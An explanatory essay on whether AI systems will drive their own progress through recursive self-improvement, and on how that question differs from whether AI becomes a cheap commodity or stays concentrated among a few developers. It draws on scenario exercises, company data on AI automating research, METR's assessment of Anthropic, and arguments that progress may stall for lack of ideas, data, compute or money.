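# If AI does not improve itself: scenarios for AI as a commodity, and what they mean for economies and policy

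## Self-improvement and commodification: two separate questions

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI systems helps to build a better next one. AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments, and many forecasts assume that progress will soon become self-reinforcing. If this fails to happen, AI would not necessarily become an ordinary input that many firms sell cheaply, like memory chips.

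That conclusion conflates two questions. The technical question is whether AI progress can keep speeding up without adding ever more people and computing power. The market question is whether buyers can swap one company's model for another's, so that competition holds the price down. Answering no to the technical question does not settle the market question.

### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's reactor

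The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

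The argument has a gap at the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the step after that might take longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. He had already popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and may have coined it, in writings of 2001 and 2008.

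He started from a simpler process, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour hung on one number, k: roughly, how many new neutrons each neutron gives rise to by splitting atoms. Below 1 the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. He used it to sort the positions people held:

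- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only a little further than one.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** The world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI contributes to itself, and growth quickens gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view, with some hesitation, to the economist Robin Hanson.
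- **Explosion (k far above 1).** An AI puts its gains straight back into its own hardware and algorithms and pulls away from human growth rates.

The three paths that people now debate are milder versions of these cases. In a *stall*, capability growth slows sharply or stops while existing AI keeps spreading. Under *human-paced progress*, AI keeps improving and helps with research, but people, computing power and institutions still set the speed. In *self-sustaining acceleration*, progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. A stall today would bring much more change than Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which life went on mostly as before for centuries, because it would start from systems that already do a good deal of skilled work.

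### Automating research is not the same as accelerating it

By 2026 writers were using the term in different senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". (Anthropic develops the Claude models.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reports that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly all technologies, while others use it for acceleration without requiring full automation. The paper drops the term and defines three narrower ones. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. *Self-sustaining acceleration* has the meaning given above. An *intelligence explosion*,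 in the paper's strict sense, means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. This is a stronger condition than self-sustaining acceleration, because a growth rate can rise for ever without capability becoming infinite at any finite time.

Automating AI research does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, and each new model works twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement also takes twice as much work as the last, new models arrive at a constant pace. If it takes four times as much work, each model takes twice as long to develop as the one before, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the work grows more slowly than the speed. Shortages can also slow progress, for example if thousands of AI researchers have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

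Acceleration can also happen without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues' definition holds the number of human researchers constant but does not require it to be zero. Even if the researchers' work could be automated, regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing it.

Fast progress is weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If a developer doubles its spending on chips and its models improve faster, the extra speed may have come from the chips. If its engineers become four times as productive and stay at that level, the company progresses faster, but self-sustaining acceleration requires the speed to keep rising. The relevant measure is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. Here, it is how much a gain in AI raises the rate of further gains. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this elasticity is still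 too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be growing.

### What the developers sell

*Training* is building a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, until it performs well. Developers pay most of the cost of training before the first sale. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a request, which uses computing power every time. The *marginal cost* of AI, the cost of supplying one more unit, is therefore mainly the computing cost of one more request. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters others can download and run. Many companies can therefore sell inference on the same model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

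*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute (computing power) a given capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains bear on both questions because better methods advance the frontier and also let latecomers use much less compute to reproduce what the frontier could do a few years ago.

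Capability is hard to measure. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, so models can be compared even after the best ones have topped out on older tests. Another common measure, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations but consider both measures flawed.

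Computer memory is a good example of a commodity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory chips, and they build them to shared standards. A laptop maker can buy from any of them, so none can charge much more than the others for long. In a *commodity market* like this, buyers treat the sellers' products as interchangeable, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of supply. Such a market can have only a few sellers, and a shortage can still raise the price for everybody. A *concentrated market* for AI, as the term is used here, is one in which a few developers can charge well above the cost of supply. Both kinds of market can have the same number of developers, so the test is whether customers can switch to another supplier when one raises its price.

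The difference is unusually large for AI because training a model costs far more than answering one more request. If competition drove prices down to the marginal cost of inference, users would benefit greatly, but developers would have no margin left to pay for the next model.

### The scenarios now in use

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark set out three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, either because more data and computing might not produce research judgement or because chip factories and power grids might not keep up. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, workers and governments, would still continue. They already see 100-person companies becoming able to do the work of 1,000-person ones. They think this future is unlikely and include it for completeness.

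They think a second future is more likely, in which AI does much of the development work while people choose research directions and judge the results. Progress is then limited by Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts set the overall pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck because there was so much new code. The last future they describe is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and the pace depends on the supply of computing power or on how quickly the systems find efficiencies. This is close to self-sustaining acceleration but not the same, because a fully automated laboratory might still need more chips each year to keep speeding up.

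Favaro and Clark extrapolated the three futures from public benchmarks and Anthropic's internal data, without a formal scenario method. Their ranking of the futures therefore relies partly on one company's account of its own work. They wanted governments and rival companies to discuss how to slow or pause frontier development in a way that each could verify. The futures differ only in how AI develops, and Favaro and Clark do not consider how many companies would sell it or at what price.

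The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and the market differs among them. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful, narrow applications. In Big AI, a handful of companies dominate with capable agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after safety incidents, while Arms Race is about the rivalry between the United States and China. In Take-off, AI automates nearly all of its own development. Each scenario has two possible endings.

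The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wanted to give policymakers a range of futures to test their plans against. Between August 2024 and April 2025, it listed 25 factors and narrowed them to nine, including whether AI could speed up AI research threefold and whether one developer would lead by a year. It treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. The Centre chose not to assign probabilities to the resulting scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place them on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and admit that neither is precisely defined.

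The selection of scenarios has a bias that matters for anyone interested in cheap AI. The Centre left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it thought those worlds were unlikely. We therefore can't infer how likely calm, open futures are from their shortage in the set. The scenarios' dates are also outdated. Plateau has progress levelling off by late 2026, but in June 2026 Favaro and Clark had not yet seen any capability they measure depart from its trend.

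Two government-backed exercises separate the two questions more clearly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British departments stress-test policy, scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability and separately on distribution, meaning how widely frontier development and access are spread. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, but 3 and 5 respectively on distribution. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 on capability, but 3 and 1 respectively on distribution. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop that a Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office held in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. It describes five trajectories, from stall to exponential growth, and treats the number of leading developers as a separate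 variable.

### Three paths, two markets

Crossing the paths with the markets gives six combinations. The published scenarios fill some of them well and others only roughly.

| Path of progress | Commodity market | Concentrated market |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Open Frontier (Government Office for Science): progress slows and cheap open-weight models do most jobs | Silicon Blackmail, an ending of Big AI (Centre for Future Generations), is the nearest case: five firms turn from raw capability to locking customers in |
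| Human-paced progress | The Agent Economy, the other ending of Big AI (Centre for Future Generations), is the nearest case: agents improve, and European and open models give buyers a choice | Transformation Economy (Government Office for Science): two US companies hold nearly the whole market |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Take-off (Centre for Future Generations): a rival answers a leading system within two months and releases smaller versions openly | Hyperpower (Cass-Beggs and da Mota): a single superintelligence exists, under human control |

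The top row makes the main point. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips after 2028 and progress slows. Businesses short of computing power turn to open-weight models, which have nearly caught up with the closed ones, and the leading developers lose much of their value. Self-improvement disappoints in Silicon Blackmail too: agents speed up engineering but cannot come up with promising hypotheses. There, however, five American firms own the cloud services, phone operating systems and office software through which people reach AI, and Washington has barred cloud providers from hosting the largest open-weight training runs. Customers stay because they have no viable alternative. (Capability still creeps upward in this story, so it sits near the border with the middle row.)

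A stall could by itself reduce competition. In the Centre's "bright winter", the gentler ending of Plateau, investors pull out, start-ups fail and only the biggest companies look secure. Prices stay low because open models already exist. Without those models, the same slump might leave a few surviving companies free to charge what they like.

Under human-paced progress, whether AI becomes a commodity depends heavily on how far the followers lag behind the leaders. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models trail by around 18 months, and only two companies can afford the training runs that leading systems need. AI is still affordable for most uses in that scenario and far cheaper than hiring a person, but a firm with pricing power can charge much less than a salary while keeping its price well above the cost of supply. The Agent Economy is more open, since a European developer rivals the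 American systems on most popular tasks, but its buyers still care whose agent they use. None of these scenario sets contains a pure case of steadily improving, fully interchangeable models. Towards 2030, the Government Office for Science expects a highly concentrated frontier with increasingly commoditised AI behind it, so one company could buy in both markets.

The bottom row shows that success at self-improvement does not determine whether AI becomes a commodity either. In Take-off, the leading American company sells access to a superintelligent system, and two months later a Chinese rival releases its own in three sizes, two of them with open weights. In Hyperpower, there is no second system to switch to.

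Whether AI improves itself affects how likely it is to become a commodity, but doesn't settle the question. Competitors can catch up more easily if the frontier stops advancing, whereas a leader could get too far ahead to catch if progress accelerates. The pace of AI progress also limits how far AI can raise *total factor productivity*, the output per unit of combined labour and capital, which is the usual measure of technological gain. Market structure does more to determine whether developers keep that gain as profit or users receive it as *consumer surplus*, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

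## The case that AI will soon drive its own progress

Most people who expect AI to drive its own progress think this hasn't happened yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an intelligence explosion, but one of its members, in a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, estimated the overall speed-up from the AI systems then in use at under 50%, because AI could do only some parts of research. The group expects the pace to jump roughly when AI can do all of the research, so its members don't treat a small speed-up now as evidence against a large one later.

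In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% for 2027. If this has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods are fundamentally deficient and that people will have to invent something new. His estimate covers only automation, which would not guarantee faster progress.

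OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also hopes that AI companies will slow down voluntarily until they agree on safety standards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broad slowdown, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

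### From writing code to choosing experiments

Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic. Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to an engineer's career, in which juniors carry out tasks others have specified, more experienced engineers work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. They say Claude can now find its own method in engineering and can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still well behind them at choosing goals.

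In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

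The count is still somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He had to assume that code is still as good and concise as it was before 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as their own, but not all do, and some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his modelling.

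For experiments, the cleanest comparison is a task that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, and could go further with more time. The models' scores can be compared with one another because the task stays the same, but a speed-up of 52 times means little by itself, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

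In a harder trial, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

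Choosing what to try next is closer to what researchers call taste. Anthropic searched research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

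The selection favours the models, because the person had made a poor choice in every case. Anthropic therefore ran the test on another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply prefer whatever a model writes. But this second set favours the people, and neither result shows how often Claude would win at an ordinary moment. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same test is better evidence of improvement than either score is of good judgement.

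### How much of the work AI does

Both companies have also tried to measure AI's share of their everyday research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Because AL3 and AL4 differ partly in how closely a person directs the work, some of the rise could come from staff trusting Claude more.

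OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its September target for an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

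Those hours measure how much work people hand over, but not how much of that work they needed. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown a lot as well. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

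Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Favaro and Clark suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had more serious doubts about an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It criticised the sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

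### Why ordinary research might be enough

In all of this work, people still decide what a laboratory should pursue, and that choice may matter most. Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Inventions such as the transformer, the architecture behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Clark calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. He expects AI to be able to advance itself even if it stays fairly uncreative, though more slowly than if it had new ideas.

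Public benchmarks support part of the argument. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench sets AI agents the harder task of improving small open-weight models by training them further. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had made. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such tests may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

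Favaro and Clark conclude that progress would still accelerate and compound even if Claude never developed good taste in choosing research directions. If making those choices is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more research.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half needs another assumption. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI takes over the other 95%, one person can direct 20 times as much work. That would transform a laboratory, but Amdahl's law limits the gain to 20-fold unless the remaining 5% shrinks too.

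So AI probably has to get better at judgement as well for the speed to keep rising. Favaro and Clark think it might, because AI systems used to fail at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles and then became good at both. They see the next-step test as an early sign that research taste is improving in the same way. In May 2026 Clark still thought AI could not invent radically new ideas, and gave this as his reason for not expecting full automation in 2027.

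### An outside look at Anthropic

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before Favaro and Clark's essay appeared, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected the essay was an attempt to stir up hype. Outsiders need some way to check the figures, though a company's interest in them doesn't make them false.

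In November 2026, METR published the first results of its study of Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, and METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

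METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of it, mainly by assisting human researchers. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff now claimed to be up to 12 times as fast, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

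This is better evidence than a count of merged lines because it concerns how fast the models improve. It also surprised METR's team, which had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

However, the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR says the lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The higher figure also relies on models that the public cannot test. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic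 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In August, Anthropic judged that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even a doubling could be a one-time increase. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

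### Would the leader pull away?

If AI does begin to improve itself, one developer could compound its advantage by using each new model to help build the next before rivals catch up. After a few rounds, the rivals' models could no longer do the same jobs, and the market would become concentrated. Pachocki says OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improvement because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

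Amodei has similarly argued that recursive self-improvement could secure America's lead over China. Parker Whitfill, an economics researcher, doubts that a lead would be so safe. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would take the lead after spending far less than OpenAI, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop competitors from using GPT-8 this way, and Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown how it could do so, legally or technically.

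A developer could respond by keeping its best model inside the company and selling a weaker or narrower one. It could also ration access, which would hurt a rival if automated research needs a lot of computing. Companies already do some of this. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its o1-preview model partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Secrecy would fail if someone stole the model's weights, but a thief or a customer would still need enough chips to train the next model.

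Whitfill's objection is therefore strongest when the leading company sells its best model without restriction. A company that holds its best model back protects its lead but gives up the income from selling it, and whatever it sells instead has to compete with its rivals' models. It could be years ahead in the laboratory and still face a commodity market for its public models, unless it used the unreleased one to make products that nobody else could match.

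## The case that progress will stall

Some of the possible causes of a stall would hold AI's capabilities at a ceiling, while others would only slow further gains. The changes that forecasters expect would arrive some years later under a slowdown, but a ceiling could rule some of them out.

### Ideas get harder to find

In many industries, maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. Suppose a research team of fixed size improves training efficiency by the same amount each year, from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. Efficiency grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. It never hits a ceiling, but its growth rate keeps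 falling unless the team hires more people.

AI might supply the extra researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may not be enough. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the high branches. It quickly clears the low ones, including apples that people had missed, and then it is stuck. In a slightly simplified notation, their model is:

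apples left = λe^−(P + R) + (1 − λ)e^−P

Here λ is the share of apples that robots can reach. P and R are the search efforts of people and robots, each measured as spending multiplied by the rate at which that spending finds apples. More robot effort shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second.

Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and, for the same money, finds them five times as fast as a person. The best plan is to run it until it has picked three-quarters of the apples within its reach, then switch to paying people. Adding a second robot of the same height helps little. Similarly, if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, two may be worth less than two weeks. Each new model is like a taller robot, so it brings a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that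 the jump from the agents of March 2026 equals between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied problem.

METR (2026) tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. From interviews with two of them, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave agents their own supply of chips, let them work on the code by themselves, and looked for the budget at which people became more cost-effective than agents.

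That budget ranged from zero to about $3,000, depending on the model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but then their progress levelled off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no improvements, since their apparent gains vanished when METR reran the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that these were small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest.

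The test leaves out people working with agents, which is how AI companies mostly do research now, and the newest models it covered were behind the frontier when the results appeared. It does give fairly good evidence that each model reaches a point where it stops making progress. It is less clear whether successive models will also reach a limit, because the later models got further than the earlier ones.

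Cunningham and Shetty allow that each generation of agents could improve the next. They measure an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If doubling the time horizon lets agents find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation, progress accelerates without human help. This depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain at each stage, which nobody knows. If few remain, progress slows to the speed of the human researchers, and it would stop only if they stopped working too.

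### Better algorithms may need bigger computers

Plenty of ideas would not help if they only worked on a larger scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small model, singly and in combination, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

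Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The team compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. The other large contribution came from a better way of dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

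Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean for self-improvement. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms, T for training compute and C for capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 400 |

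In the second row, the algorithms become a hundred times better but capability does not rise, because there is too little compute to use them. Under the conventional assumption, C = A × T, the same improvement would have raised capability to 10,000. In the third row, compute doubles and capability quadruples. If compute stopped growing in the table's model, capability would stay at T², however good the automated researchers were.

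The real world is less extreme, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements helped equally at every size. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. They also covered innovations only through 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same history. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the question that matters, whether algorithms alone could cause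 a takeoff if total compute stayed constant, from easier questions that researchers can study now.

A shortage of compute could also cause laboratories to miss good ideas. An improvement that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory that can't afford large tests may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers with big budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. If that continues, cheap copies of last year's methods will help a small competitor less than one would expect from the headline efficiency figures.

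### Running out of good data

Forecasters usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for extra compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of this remainder comes from better data. He compares two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and quiz questions, chosen to make it good at benchmarks. Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure old forum posts, but that isn't usually treated as a sign of intelligence.

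Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim by comparing the effect of updating the model design, from GPT-2 to the much more recent OLMo-2, with the effect of updating the training text. The old text was about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The new text came from collections that draw on far more of the web and use trained classifiers to pick the useful parts. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design was much less important.

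This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the transformer accounted for most of the gains. Part of the explanation is that Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data, and that the usual score, how well a model predicts text, depends on which text it is tested on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change those estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Extrapolating from them is therefore unreliable, whether the forecast is for faster or slower progress.

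If better data has been the main, overlooked source of AI progress, progress could slow when good data runs short. A developer can filter the junk out of the web only once. After that it needs material made for the purpose, such as worked examples from experts and simulated tasks in which a model can practise and receive a score. Cunningham and colleagues think developers can expand the supply of this material more easily than the supply of web data, and that AI could help to make it. Simulated tasks are easiest to create where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Better data may come much more slowly for work where success takes months to judge or people disagree about what counts as success.

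A data shortage would therefore probably affect skills unevenly, with some levelling off while others kept improving. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. After searching for a data limit strong enough to stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, its author is sceptical that one exists, but concludes that data would slow the process down.

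### Chips, power and money

All of these arguments become more serious if computing power stops growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a simple model to study this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

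They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2033 on tasks that take a person a month, four years later than without the slowdown. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

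One test of the theory uses two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the amount of training varies. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for this levelling off made the delays longer, and the wait for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

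The dates deserve less weight than the proportions. They come from extending the 2019 to 2025 trend, which predates the speed-up that METR has since estimated at Anthropic. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start, so the forecast can't be evidence against it. When Whitfill and colleagues let the number of researchers affect progress too, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But those were human researchers, and a large supply of capable AI researchers might change the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, forecast a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the trend "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

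Physical shortages could slow the growth of compute. A data centre needs processors, memory chips and a connection to a power grid, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. Building more factories and power lines takes years, but it eventually relieves these shortages, so they delay progress without permanently limiting it.

Money could be a harder limit to overcome. The economist Basil Halperin argues, in forthcoming work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that investment in AI could "run out of GDP". Suppose the spending needed to keep up the pace starts at 1% of the world's output and doubles every year. After six years it would take 64% of output, and after seven it would exceed total output. Cheaper chips would delay that point, since the same money would buy more computing, but spending can't outgrow the economy for ever.

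Spending could escape this limit if AI made the economy grow much faster, because higher output would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in their models. For now, developers depend largely on outside investors, who could stop providing money long before world output limits spending. Spending would then grow no faster than the companies' income, or could even fall.

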